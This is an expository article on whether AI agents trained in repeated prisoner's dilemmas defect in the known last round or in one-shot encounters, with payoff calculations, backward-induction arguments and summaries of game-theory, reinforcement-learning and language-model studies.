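# Last-round and one-shot defection by AI agents trained in repeated games

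## Repeated games with a known last round

In a repeated game, the same players play several times in a row, each remembering what the other did before. Someone who would gain by cheating a stranger may do better to treat a regular partner fairly, because the partner can retaliate in the next round. Economists and biologists have long explained cooperation among self-interested individuals this way, and AI researchers now train and test agents in the same games.

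When both players know a round is the last, neither can reward or punish the other afterward. The same is true when two players meet only once. Game theory predicts that a self-interested player will cheat in both cases. It is harder to predict whether an AI agent will cheat after training has taught it to cooperate with partners who cooperate back. The question has some practical importance because, as Affonso (2026) points out in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, people already delegate purchases and negotiations to language models, and a deal with an unfamiliar seller may well have no second round.

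### The prisoner's dilemma

Most of the research uses one small game. Two players each choose, at the same moment, to cooperate or to defect. Their points depend on both choices (A's points come first in each cell):

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 points by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. A does better by defecting whatever B does, so defection strictly dominates cooperation. The same is true for B. Two players who both reason correctly therefore get 1 point each when they could have had 3. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither player can gain by changing alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) notes that the argument only requires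 each player to know its own payoffs.

This reasoning assumes that the points stand for everything the player cares about. Suppose A also values each of B's points at some fraction of its own. Once that fraction reaches two thirds, cooperating is at least as good for A whatever B does, so A has no reason to defect, even against a stranger in a one-shot game (played once with a partner who will not come back). A player who cooperates in a one-shot game has therefore made a mistake, doubts that the game is really one-shot, or wants something besides its own points. Much of the difficulty in interpreting the behaviour of AI agents comes from telling these explanations apart.

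In 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, had two colleagues play a game of this kind a hundred times in a row. John Nash, who commented on their draft, distinguished a game with a fixed number of rounds from one that goes on indefinitely, for which the theory is very different.

### When another round may always follow

If the same two players meet repeatedly, and after each round another follows with probability p (the continuation probability), they can never be sure that a round is the last.

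Now the future can make cooperation pay. The simplest way for a partner to arrange this is grim trigger: cooperate until the other player defects once, then defect for the rest of the game. Against grim trigger, a player who always cooperates collects 3 points now, 3 more with probability p, 3 more with probability p², and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − p). A player who defects collects 5 at once. After that the partner never cooperates again, so the best the defector can do is to keep defecting for 1 point in each round that takes place, and its total is 5 + p/(1 − p). Cooperation is at least as good when

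3/(1 − p) ≥ 5 + p/(1 − p).

Multiplying through by 1 − p gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4p, so p must be at least 1/2. Defection gains 2 points in the current round and loses 2 points in every later round, so the gain and loss are equal when the players expect exactly one later round, which happens at p = 1/2.

Tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the partner's previous move, deters defection less because it returns to cooperation as soon as the partner does. A player can defect, cooperate while being punished, then defect again, earning 5 and 0 in alternate rounds. This is unprofitable only if p is at least 2/3.

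Both strategies are forms of reciprocity, in which a player cooperates with partners who cooperate and stops cooperating with those who defect. Without reciprocity, future rounds give a player no reason to cooperate. Wang and Lin (2019), in *Pure Strategy Best Responses to Mixed Strategies in Repeated Games*, proved for infinitely repeated games that if a partner cooperates with the same probability whatever happened in the previous round, the best reply is always to defect.

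Designers of agents that learn from reward usually set a discount factor, a number below 1 by which training multiplies a reward once for each step it is delayed. Mathematically, this factor works much like p, the chance that the game continues. How much an agent values future rewards is therefore partly a design choice.

Language models sometimes miscalculate how long a match is likely to last. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) records a match with a 75 per cent chance of stopping after each round, in which a version of Google's Gemini opened with cooperation and gave as its reason that it expected four rounds. The correct expected length is 1.33 rounds, and four would be right for a 25 per cent chance of stopping. With p, the chance of continuing, at 0.25, cooperating against grim trigger earns 4 points on average and defecting earns 5.33. One rationale from one match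 proves little about Gemini in general, but it shows that a move that looks like trust in a long relationship can come from bad arithmetic.

### Ten rounds and a known end

Suppose both players know that the number of rounds, the horizon, is ten, and the partner plays tit-for-tat. Cooperating in all ten rounds earns 30 points. Cooperating nine times and defecting in round 10 earns 27 + 5 = 32. Defecting from round 9 onward earns 24 + 5 + 1 = 30, and defecting from the start earns 5 + 9 = 14. Each round earlier that the player starts defecting lowers its total by 2 points. The best plan against a partner who will play tit-for-tat to the end is therefore to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the last.

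But the partner can do the same calculation. It might plan to defect in round 10 whatever the player does, and play tit-for-tat until then. Or it might reason one step further and plan to defect in rounds 9 and 10. The player's total changes as follows.

| Player defects from | Partner: tit-for-tat to the end | Partner: defects in round 10 regardless | Partner: defects in rounds 9 and 10 regardless |
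|---|---|---|---|
| never | 30 | 27 | 24 |
| round 10 | **32** | 28 | 25 |
| round 9 | 30 | **30** | 26 |
| round 8 | 28 | 28 | **28** |
| round 1 | 14 | 14 | 14 |

If a player's partner will first defect in round k + 1 whatever happens, the player's best reply is to defect one round earlier. For every k, defecting in round k earns 5 points instead of the 3 from cooperating, and loses nothing afterwards because the partner was going to defect anyway. Each player therefore wants to defect one round before the other, and this continues until both defect from round 1 and get 10 points each instead of the 30 they could have had. This spread of defection from the last round to earlier ones is called unravelling, and solving a game from its last move to its first is called backward induction.

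*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), a paper on language-model agents that gossip about one another, contains a proof that suits learning agents well because it uses expected return, the discounted sum of rewards still to come, which reinforcement learning trains an agent to increase. In the paper's game, a donor can pay a cost c to help somebody else or keep the money. At the final step, the donor's act affects only the present payoff, which is −c for helping and 0 for keeping, so keeping is better. At any earlier step, if everybody is going to defect from the next step onward, the return from those later steps does not depend on what the donor does now, so the donor again compares −c with 0 and does better by keeping.

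In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, each player's plan is the best reply to the other's from every point the game could reach, including points the plans themselves never lead to. When both players know the number of rounds, and know that they both know it, the only such equilibrium in the repeated prisoner's dilemma is for both to plan to defect in every round, whatever has happened before. Even after nine rounds of mutual cooperation in a ten-round game, each plan still calls for defection in the tenth.

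Nash equilibrium is a looser requirement than subgame perfection. It tests the players' plans only along the path they actually take, so a plan that would cooperate after some event that never happens can still be part of one. Even so, every Nash equilibrium of the finitely repeated game leads to defection in every round, and *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* starts from this fact. To see why, consider the last round in which anyone cooperates. That player could have defected then and in every later round, gaining in that round and losing nothing afterward, because both players were going to defect anyway.

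The players need not even know the exact horizon. If they share knowledge of an upper limit, say that the game cannot run past round b, they will defect in round b should they reach it, hence in round b − 1, and so on down. What the induction cannot do without is the sharing. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* goes on to prove that a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds is enough to let cooperation back in. (Something is common knowledge if everybody knows it, everybody knows that everybody knows it, and so on without end.)

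At least one study of AI initially overlooked this condition. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) had language models play the 5, 3, 1, 0 game for fifteen rounds. The prompt gave the current round number but no hint of when the game would end. The first release still scored the models' cooperation against backward induction. The corrected version withdraws that benchmark because the models faced a game of unknown length, in which conditional cooperation can be an equilibrium. Cooperation averaged between 0.89 and 0.95 through round 15, but this is not evidence about endgame behavior because the models did not know which round was last.

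### Last-round defection and unravelling

To defect in round 10, a player needs only to want points, understand the payoffs and know that the round is the last. The partner's character is irrelevant, because defecting earns more points whatever the partner does.

Defecting in round 9 also requires a belief about the partner. Suppose there is a probability q that the partner will defect in round 10 whatever the player does, and that it will otherwise play tit-for-tat to the end. Waiting until round 10 to defect then earns 28 with probability q and 32 otherwise, while defecting from round 9 earns 30 either way. Defecting from round 9 therefore earns more on average only if q is above one half. To defect in round 8, the player has to expect the partner to defect in round 9, which the partner will do only if it expects the player to defect in round 10. Each step back adds a layer of expectations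 about expectations, so defecting in round 1 of a ten-round game requires nine layers.

An agent that cooperates for nine rounds of a ten-round game and defects in the last has found the best reply to a partner who reciprocates to the end, so its early cooperation isn't a failure of backward induction.

Game theorists have long disputed how much players must assume for full unravelling. Robert Aumann proved in *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* (1995) that common knowledge of rationality leads to the backward-induction outcome in games of perfect information, where players move one at a time and see every earlier move. The prisoner's dilemma is not such a game because its choices are simultaneous, but a version in which players take turns is. *A Necessary and Sufficient Epistemic Condition for Playing Backward Induction* (1994) gives a weaker requirement, under which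 each player must know that the players will be rational at later decisions but need not assume they were rational at earlier ones.

The economist Ken Binmore objects that rational players would not necessarily stick to their backward-induction plans once somebody has left the predicted path. This is a real concern, because even after a long run of mutual cooperation, the argument requires a player to be certain that the partner will defect next. And if cooperating "irrationally" for a while can make the partner doubt one's rationality, and so cooperate, then doing so looks rational. Philip Pettit and Robert Sugden made a related objection, that players have no right to assume they will be rational in later rounds. *Decision-making and the backward induction argument* (1999) replies with a version of the argument that needs only the weaker assumption that the players do not believe they will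 be irrational. I don't expect trained agents to settle this dispute, but it does explain why cooperation that fails to unravel is weak evidence for any conclusion.

 None of it touches the last round, where no later decision remains to have beliefs about.

Weaker assumptions also allow cooperation in the early rounds. If a player believes there is some chance that the partner plays tit-for-tat, as in the reputation model of David Kreps and colleagues, there are equilibria in which both defect only near the end. Players might also ignore small differences in payoff. Cooperating throughout against tit-for-tat earns 30 points out of a possible 32, and 300 out of 302 in a hundred-round game, where the difference is hard for a person or a learning algorithm to detect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that models of this sort have many thoroughly uncooperative equilibria as well as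 cooperative ones.

*New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* (2026) analyses a case relevant to machines, in which a player must follow grim trigger with the same probability in every round and cannot lower that probability in the last round alone. Any shift towards defection then affects all rounds equally, and an average round has (H − 1)/2 rounds after it, where H is the number of rounds. Mutual grim trigger is an equilibrium under this restriction if and only if (H − 1)(R − P) ≥ 2(T − R), where the payoffs are T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1. With these payoffs, two such players can sustain cooperation in games as short as three rounds, even when both know the length.

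### Three kinds of agent

Many artificial agents cannot tell which round is last. An agent acts on a policy, a rule fixed by training that maps its observations to actions. If nothing in its input reveals how many rounds remain, the agent cannot treat the last round differently. Any input that does reveal this is a clock, such as a round counter combined with a known horizon, or a sentence in a prompt. An agent with a clock is horizon-aware only if it knows how many rounds remain and lets that affect its choices.

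The simplest agents are small networks trained by reward in repeated games. They start with no knowledge and play many rounds, and training makes actions that led to higher returns more likely. If such a network reciprocates, it learned to do so from the payoffs and the partners it met. Affonso cites work on similar agents outside the laboratory dilemma, in which Q-learning agents that set prices, keeping a running estimate of each action's value, learned to collude without being instructed to.

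Other researchers fine-tune a language model with rewards from repeated dilemmas. The game's payoffs shape this agent too, but the model has already been trained on an enormous amount of human writing, some of it about fairness and some about the game itself. Its reciprocity could therefore come from the payoffs, the earlier training, or both.

Other experiments prompt general language models to play without training them on the game. Affonso tested 25 such models from seven developers. In the prisoner's dilemma, each prompt gave the payoffs, the full history of moves and the words "10 rounds total", and labelled the options with neutral letters so that the model did not see the words "cooperate" and "defect". Most published results on language models and known endings come from experiments like this. A prompted model that defects in round 10 has shown that it can identify the dominant move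 in a game described to it. But it did not learn to cooperate through partners punishing it for defecting, so its defection is poor evidence about what happens to cooperation learned that way.

### What experiments measure

The most direct measure of last-round defection is the last-round cooperation rate, the share of games in which an agent cooperates in the final round. In theory, this rate is zero for a self-interested agent that knows which round is last. The rate alone is ambiguous, because an agent that defects in every round also scores zero.

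Researchers therefore also look at the drop from earlier rounds. Affonso compares each model's final-round cooperation rate with its average over rounds 1 to 8, leaving out round 9, where unravelling would first show. An endgame effect is a fall in cooperation in the final rounds of a game whose ending the agent knows. An agent that falls from 90 per cent to zero has one, whereas a fall from 2 per cent to zero leaves little to explain. Cooperation can also decay for reasons unrelated to the ending, such as a breakdown in round 6 from which the players never recovered, so the cleanest comparison is with the same game at the same length with the ending hidden.

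The round in which an agent first defects measures unravelling. Against a tit-for-tat partner, the best reply is to cooperate until round 10 and then defect. An earlier first defection suggests that the agent expects its partner to defect early, has miscounted the rounds, or was never very cooperative. Only unprovoked defections should count, because an agent that copies its partner's defection in round 7 is reciprocating.

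The last measure is the one-shot cooperation rate, the share of single encounters with a stranger in which the agent cooperates. The agent has the same incentive to defect as in a final round, but no history with its partner. By round 10 the partner may have cooperated nine times, and an agent might reciprocate even though this lowers its own payoff. An agent that cooperates in final rounds but defects against strangers is behaving as if it owed its partner something, and the gap between the two rates roughly measures this effect.

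All four measures depend on the recorded move being the agent's own. In the games that Pechon-Elkins and Chun audited, a cap on answer length made some models return nothing, and the software silently filled in a fixed move.

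## The case that trained agents will defect once the ending is known

On the simplest view, a trained agent reciprocates because training reinforces the moves that earn more reward. Partners who retaliate reduce the reward from defecting, so the agent learns to cooperate with partners who cooperate back. When no later round remains in which partners can retaliate, defection earns more. An agent that met this situation in training and could recognise it will have learned to defect there, however cooperative it was until then.

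This gives a sharp prediction for the last round and a much looser one for the rounds before it.

### What the last round teaches

Many reinforcement learners estimate the return from each action in each situation. After every move, the algorithm shifts its estimate slightly toward a target, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the next situation. When an episode (one complete game) ends, there is no next situation, so the target is the reward alone. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2018) gives this rule for "time-aware" agents, whose input includes the number of steps remaining.

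In round 10 of a ten-round dilemma, if the partner has cooperated throughout and does so again, the target is 3 each time the agent cooperates and 5 each time it defects. The agent only has to try defection in round 10 often enough for defection's estimated value to exceed cooperation's, and it can do this without understanding that the game is ending.

An agent can learn to defect in the last round from a small number of tries. Suppose its estimate for cooperating there has settled at 3, its estimate for defecting is still 0, and each update moves an estimate a tenth of the way to its target. With a target of 5, the estimate for defecting after n tries is 5(1 − 0.9ⁿ), which passes 3 on the ninth try. If the agent moves at random in 5 per cent of rounds, and half of those moves are defections, it defects in round 10, the last round, about once in forty games, so nine tries take about 360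 games. If exploration stops before that, the agent can go on cooperating in the last round simply because it has tried defecting too few times to learn its value.

Pardo and colleagues give a toy problem with the same structure. At each step, an agent can stay where it is for no reward, or jump for a reward of 1 into a trap that gives a penalty of 1 in every later step. A time-aware agent can learn to stay put until the final step and then jump, while the best an agent without a clock can do is never jump. The trap is like a partner who never forgives, because defection also brings a quick gain and a long punishment, and there is no punishment if the gain comes last. In a simulated robotics task, a time-aware one-legged hopping agent was rewarded for distance and learned to throw itself forward just before time ran out, when falling could no longer reduce its later reward. That task had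 no partner to betray, but it does show that an agent can learn to exploit the last moment through ordinary training.

Two design choices can keep an agent from learning to defect in the last round. One is to hide the round number. To an agent that cannot tell round 3 from round 10, a ten-round game seems to end at random, with a chance of about one in ten each round. That resembles a continuation probability of 0.9, well above the 2/3 at which tit-for-tat deters defection. The other is to add the estimated value of the next situation to the learning target even when time has run out, which Pardo and colleagues recommend when the time limit is only a convenience of training and the real task goes on. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a partner who plays grim trigger, the last-round target becomes 3 + 0.9 × 30 = 30 for cooperating and 5 + 0.9 × 10 = 14 for defecting, so the agent learns to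 cooperate in round 10 after a one-line change to the training code.

### Why the earlier rounds are different

In round 9 the target includes the value of round 10, which depends on the partner. Defecting in round 9 therefore has a higher value than cooperating only once the partner has learned to defect in round 10 whatever happens in round 9.

Unravelling therefore moves through training one round at a time, and each step has to wait for the partner's policy to change. Against a tit-for-tat program that never learns, it stops after the first step. Between two learners, it can stop before it reaches the first round, because random exploration has to discover a long chain of steps and designers usually reduce exploration as training goes on. *Learning Collusion in Episodic, Inventory-Constrained Markets* (2024) gives this as the reason why simulated pricing agents did not compete from the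 start, but kept prices high for most of an episode and undercut each other near its end.

Cooperation in early rounds can also be the right answer. Consider a game of only two rounds, with a partner who plays tit-for-tat with probability q and otherwise defects twice. Cooperating and then defecting earns 3 + 5 = 8 against tit-for-tat and 0 + 1 = 1 against the defector, which averages to 1 + 7q. Defecting twice earns 6 and 2, an average of 2 + 4q. Cooperation in the first round pays if

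1 + 7q > 2 + 4q, that is, if q > 1/3.

Cooperating in both rounds earns 6q, less than 1 + 7q for every q. Doubt about the partner changes the best move in round 1 but not in round 2.

In longer games, a smaller chance of meeting a tit-for-tat partner is enough to make early cooperation worthwhile. With H rounds, the player can test the partner by cooperating in round 1, which loses 1 point if the partner always defects. If the partner plays tit-for-tat, cooperating until the last round earns 2H − 2 points more than constant defection. Testing raises the player's expected score when q, the probability of a tit-for-tat partner, exceeds 1/(2H − 1), which is one in five for three rounds and one in nineteen for ten. This applies even to a learning agent that has no belief about q. If one in ten of its training partners plays tit-for-tat and the rest always defect, its average return over ten-round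 games will be higher if it cooperates first and defects last.

### Reputation in a longer game

The partner in that example is either a reciprocator or a plain defector. A cleverer partner would pretend to be a reciprocator. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) analyzed this case in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*. They wanted to know whether self-interested players could cooperate without making a mistake, because experiments kept showing people cooperating for a good part of games in which theory allowed only defection.

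In the paper's main model, player B thinks there is a small probability δ that player A can play only tit-for-tat. Otherwise, A is an ordinary player who tries to maximize its points. The paper studies sequential equilibria, in which every move must be the best one given what the player believes at that point, and beliefs must follow from the moves so far.

If it ever becomes common knowledge that A is an ordinary player, backward induction leads both players to defect for the rest of the game. An ordinary A can prevent this only by playing as tit-for-tat would, because any other move reveals that it is ordinary. Suppose B has just cooperated. If A defects now, it gains at most one good round, followed by mutual defection to the end. If A cooperates, B can exploit it at most once, and after that A can expect a return that grows with δ times the number of rounds left, since B also does well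 by cooperating with a partner who might really be playing tit-for-tat. With enough rounds remaining, A does best to keep imitating tit-for-tat.

Kreps and colleagues put a number on "enough". They scale the payoffs so that mutual defection is worth 0 and mutual cooperation 1, and write a for the payoff from exploiting a cooperator and b for the payoff from being exploited. Leaving aside equilibria that another equilibrium improves on for one player at no cost to the other, nobody defects while more than

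1 + (2a − 4b + 2δ)/δ

rounds remain. The length of the game does not appear in the formula, so the stretch of possible defection at the end stays the same size however long the game is.

For the payoffs 5, 3, 1, 0, a = 2 and b = −1/2, so the expression becomes 3 + 6/δ. If δ is one in a hundred, defection is confined to the last 603 rounds, which guarantees cooperation for roughly the first 400 rounds of a thousand-round game. In a ten-round game, the bound guarantees no cooperation unless δ is above 6/7. Kreps and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is loose. For one set of payoffs, with δ close to 1, it allows ten rounds of defection where they expect only one. Still, people who cite the model to explain cooperation in ten-round games are relying more on its general idea than on its theorem.

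Cooperation can survive even if B knows that A is not bound to tit-for-tat. As long as A is unsure whether B knows, A will keep playing as if bound to it and B will go along, because both gain. Doubt about the other player's values supports cooperation less reliably. In a second model, each player suspects that the other might prefer mutual cooperation to exploiting a cooperator. Cooperation until the last few rounds is then one possible equilibrium, but so is constant defection, and if only one player has this doubt, constant defection is the only equilibrium. The difference matters for machines because it is far more natural to suspect a trained network of following a fixed rule than to suspect a person.

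Reputation has no use in the last round, so an ordinary A defects and so does B. In the model, a player that cooperates in round 10 must really have been playing tit-for-tat.

### Selection without reasoning

Training resembles natural selection more than deliberation, so simulations of evolving populations are a closer comparison. Cooperative strategies flourished in the best-known of these, by the political scientist Robert Axelrod. Nachbar (1989), in *The evolution of cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, traced that success to the limited set of strategies, which meant that constant defection was not an equilibrium. In his own simulations, which restored that equilibrium, exploiters eventually wiped out cooperation, but a population could first look settled for a long time, with a good deal of cooperation. Somebody who halted a training run during that time would have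 agents that cooperate for most of the game, and no sign that further training would have ended the cooperation.

Lindgren and Verendel (2013), in *Evolutionary Exploration of the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, show how cooperation can unravel from the last round backward. Each strategy in their model cooperates with cooperators up to a certain round and then defects. Strategies with above-average scores become more common, and a small rate of mutation keeps all of them in the population. In a ten-round game, the population starts out willing to cooperate to the end. The strategy that defects only in round 10 scores higher and takes over, then is replaced by one that defects from round 9 on, and so on until constant defection prevails. The population follows the steps of backward induction, though none of its members reasons about the game. At a low mutation rate, it stays at constant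 defection.

They then add two types that react differently to the opening move. A "Convincer" cooperates in the first two rounds even if its partner opens with defection. A "Follower" opens with defection but starts cooperating if its partner opened with cooperation. Among constant defectors, a Follower scores the same as everyone else, so Followers can become more common by chance. Once there are enough of them, Convincers do well and cooperation returns for a while before unravelling again. When the temptation to defect is modest and the payoff for mutual defection is low, this cycle persists however rare mutation becomes, although the cooperative phases take up a smaller share of it as mutation falls. Longer games widen the range of payoffs that support the cycle. Early-round cooperation can therefore return, but players who cooperate through the final round are always at a disadvantage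 to those who stop just before it.

The grim-trigger theorem in *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* is the only result here in which cooperation survives the last round, and it depends on restricting what a player can do. A player who must follow grim trigger with the same probability in every round can sustain cooperation if the game has at least three rounds. With only two rounds, punishment lasts half a round on average, so a defector gains 2 points and loses only 1.

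Defecting in the last round alone would still earn more, but the player can't do it without also becoming less cooperative in every other round. This describes an agent with no clock quite well, but not a time-aware agent that stores a separate estimate for each round. A neural network is somewhere between the two. It uses the same weights in every round, so an update made for round 10 can change its behaviour in round 4, though enough training on a clear clock signal should teach it to treat the two rounds differently. Whether grim trigger survives a known ending therefore depends on how finely the agent can adjust its behaviour, which can't be determined from theory alone.

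### What follows, and what could be done about it

If the view is right, cooperation in the middle of a game predicts nothing about its end. Two agents might behave identically for nine rounds, one because defection would be punished and the other because it values its partner's points. More observations of round 5 would not tell them apart. Some of the language models Affonso tested cooperated up to round 9 but never in round 10.

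Training agents on short games with announced endings may also make them pessimistic about cooperation in later games. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) describes language-model agents that played a sequence of such games. In the last round of a three-round dilemma, an agent running on the model Mixtral reasoned that its partner had cooperated twice and no rounds remained, so it should defect. The paper links such lessons to what it calls learned pessimism. It also describes an agent that learned in a six-round game without punishment that cooperation was fragile, then carried that lesson into a ten-round game where punishment was available. These are single reasoning traces, so they illustrate the problem but don't show how common it is.

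The obvious remedy is to end the game at random, keeping the chance of another round constant and at least 1/2 against grim trigger or 2/3 against tit-for-tat.

A random ending can sustain cooperation only if the chance of continuing stays high in every round the players might reach. In the first version of their paper, Pechon-Elkins and Chun described a game with a hidden length of 7 or 15 rounds and a known upper limit, though their models never played it. If players knew the two possible lengths, cooperation would unravel completely. Anyone who reached round 8 would know that round 15 was the last, so both players would defect from round 8 on. They would then have no future cooperation to protect in round 7, so they would defect there too, and likewise in every earlier round.

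Hiding the ending has a similar weakness. Pardo and colleagues note that elapsed time is all an agent needs when the limit never varies, so if training games always last ten rounds, an agent that can remember how many have passed can tell when the tenth arrives. Uncertainty about the length makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. According to *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, the slight doubt that allows cooperation also allows Nash equilibria close to any other feasible outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure alone. Many of those outcomes are worse than mutual cooperation.

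Sometimes the ending cannot be hidden, as when a contract has a final delivery or a seller is leaving the market. Deng (2014), in *The security deposit for finitely repeated Prisoner's dilemma*, proposes that each player leave a deposit with a trusted third party. Whoever breaks the agreement first loses the deposit, and both players defect from then on. Players who keep to it get their deposit back at the end and lose only the interest. Deng sets the deposit at the difference between the best payoff from defecting and the worst from cooperating, which is 5 points here, and says a smaller one might be enough. Any deposit above 2 points would be enough, because defecting in round 10 would then earn less than 3 against a cooperator, where cooperating earns 3, and less than −1 against a defector, where cooperating earns 0. The deposit does not have to grow with the length of the game, since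 a player can lose it only once.

The deposit directly changes a learning agent's target for the last round. That target is only the immediate reward, so the penalty has to come in the same round as the defection, and the agent has to experience it during training.

### Does the agent have to want the points?

It is doubtful that the agent tries to maximise its reward when it acts, though the argument so far may seem to assume this. Training uses reward to adjust a network's weights. When training ends, the reward usually ends too, and the network need not represent points or act to get more of them. A network that learned to cooperate with cooperators may still do so in round 10, even if defecting would score more points.

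For agents trained with a known ending, however, the argument doesn't require the agent to want anything. Lindgren and Verendel use Ken Binmore's distinction between *eductive* processes, in which players reason their way to an equilibrium, and *evolutive* ones, in which selection brings a population to one. The last-round argument is evolutive. The ninth try at defection in round 10 raises the agent's estimate of the value of defecting above its estimate for cooperating. From then on, the agent defects when the clock shows the last round, with no more calculation than it used to cooperate in round 4.

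This reply is convincing, but only for endings that occurred in training. Suppose an agent learned in ten-round games against partners who play grim trigger, and now meets a stranger for a single round. Its input is an empty history, as it was at the start of every training game. Its learned estimates are 32 for cooperating and 14 for defecting, because they include nine later rounds that will not happen this time. If the stranger cooperates, the true values are 3 and 5. Training has not corrected the estimates, so the agent will cooperate. The objection holds only for an agent that can recognise that the encounter is a single one, work out afresh what each move is worth, and defect on that basis.

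## The case that learned cooperation outlasts its payoff

An agent that cooperates with a stranger only because its estimates come from longer games is making a mistake, and enough single encounters in training would correct it. Some researchers make the stronger claim that learning among regular partners can leave a general tendency to cooperate, which persists even where cooperation brings the agent no benefit. Most of their arguments were first made to explain human behaviour. *Are Humans Too Generous and Too Punitive?* gives the example of a traveller who tips a waiter in a country she never plans to visit again. The law does not require the tip, nobody she knows is watching, and the waiter will have no chance to return the favour.

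### Two errors with unequal costs

Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011), in *Evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty can explain human generosity*, start from the fact that nobody can be certain an encounter is a one-off, because two people might meet again as long as both are alive. Cooperating with someone you never meet again wastes one favour, but refusing to cooperate with a future partner can lose you years of exchange. Since nobody can always avoid both errors, natural selection should favour people who often make the first and rarely make the second.

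Their simulations supply numbers for a worked case. Cooperating costs a player 1 point and gives the partner 3, and mutual defection is worth nothing. Half of all pairs meet once, and the other half play ten rounds on average, with a constant chance of continuing. Each player gets a noisy clue about which kind of pair it is in. At a middling level of noise, a player who concludes that the encounter is single will be wrong 16 per cent of the time. If the partner plays tit-for-tat, the player's total is:

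| | Encounter is single (84%) | More rounds may follow (16%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Play tit-for-tat** | 2 | 20 | 4.88 |
| **Always defect** | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Defecting gains 1 point if the player is right that the game is one-shot and loses 17 if it is wrong. Cooperation therefore earns more on average, even though the player correctly believes that the game is probably one-shot. With these payoffs and an average of ten rounds, cooperation earns more whenever the chance of a repeated game is above 1 in 18, or about 5.6 per cent.

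Delton and colleagues simulated populations of 500 agents for 10,000 generations, in which agents left offspring in proportion to their points. In one set of simulations, agents judged whether an encounter was one-shot or repeated as accurately as the clues allowed. Their probability of cooperating when they believed it was one-shot started near zero and could evolve. It rose to 96 per cent in the setting above, and to 87 per cent when repeated games averaged only five rounds. With clearer clues, which left a 7 per cent chance of error, it still reached 47 per cent for ten-round games.

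In the other set, agents always acted on their beliefs, but the amount of evidence they needed to form a belief could evolve, and they became very hard to convince that an encounter was one-shot. By the end, they cooperated in about 60 per cent of real one-shot encounters and defected in only 1 per cent of repeated ones. An observer who saw only the moves could not tell whether an agent knew an encounter was one-shot and cooperated anyway, or never quite believed it was one-shot.

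For trained networks, this is a claim about the best policy, so longer training in the same environment would strengthen the behaviour. The environment has to mix single and repeated encounters that the network's inputs do not fully separate, and the repeated games have to be long enough that mistaking one for a single encounter forfeits a large payoff. Delton and colleagues built the first condition into every simulation. They defend it for people on the grounds that our ancestors travelled on foot and lived in small groups, where a first meeting made a second one likely. *Reply to McNally and Tanner* (2011) adds that people are also uncertain about which move is the last. A programmer, however, can give a network a round counter that is always accurate. When the counter shows the last round, the chance of a further round is zero, and the same calculation favours defection.

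### Partners who forgive

McNally and Tanner objected that the simulated agents could only play tit-for-tat or always defect, whereas a hesitant player might defect first and start cooperating if the interaction continued. Delton and colleagues replied that including such players would weaken selection for generosity but not reverse it, and that hesitancy could not explain why people are generous on the first move.

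With the numbers above, the reply does not hold against tit-for-tat. A hesitant player saves 1 point in the first round. Tit-for-tat punishes the hesitation only once, so the player loses 3 points in round 2 if that round takes place. The chance of that is 0.16 × 0.9, so the expected loss is 0.43 points, less than the 1 point saved. Longer relationships don't change this, because the loss is confined to a single round.

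The original argument holds again against a grim-trigger partner, so the case for one-shot generosity depends on unforgiving partners. Experimenters could test this, because networks trained with partners who never forgive should cooperate more with strangers than networks trained with tit-for-tat partners, so long as neither can reliably tell a single encounter from the start of a longer one. Zefferman, who recreated the original simulations with help from Delton and Krasnow, also rejects their explanation in *Direct Reciprocity Under Uncertainty Does Not Explain One-shot Cooperation*.

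### Habits and second thoughts

The agents in those simulations inherit their generosity. The social heuristics hypothesis, from the psychologist David Rand and colleagues, is about what people learn in one lifetime, which is closer to how a network is trained. Under this hypothesis, cooperating becomes automatic because it usually benefits people in daily life, where they meet again and hear about one another. They then carry the habit into unfamiliar situations, such as an anonymous laboratory game, and drop it only if they think about what is different.

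Bear and Rand (2016), in *Intuition, deliberation, and the evolution of cooperation*, turned this into a model. Bear, Kagan and Rand (2017), in *Co-evolution of cooperation and cognition*, restate it and then relax its assumptions. A share *s* of encounters have future consequences, and in these cooperating is the best reply to a cooperator. The rest are one-shot dilemmas, in which a player can give up c to give its partner b but does best by defecting. A player who relies on intuition responds the same way in both kinds of encounter, with no loss of payoff. Deliberation correctly identifies the kind of encounter, but it lowers the player's payoff by an amount that varies from one encounter to the next.

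Two strategies are stable. An agent can defect by habit and never deliberate, or, if *s* is greater than c/b, it can cooperate by habit and sometimes stop to think. For the second kind of agent, deliberation is only useful when it uncovers a single dilemma, where it saves c. The most it should pay to deliberate is therefore

c(1 − *s*).

Suppose b is 4, c is 1 and the cost of deliberating is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If 80 per cent of encounters are repeated, deliberation is worth at most 0.2, so the agent deliberates in one encounter out of five and cooperates by habit in the other four, even when they are one-shot. If only half of encounters are repeated, it cooperates in half of the one-shot ones.

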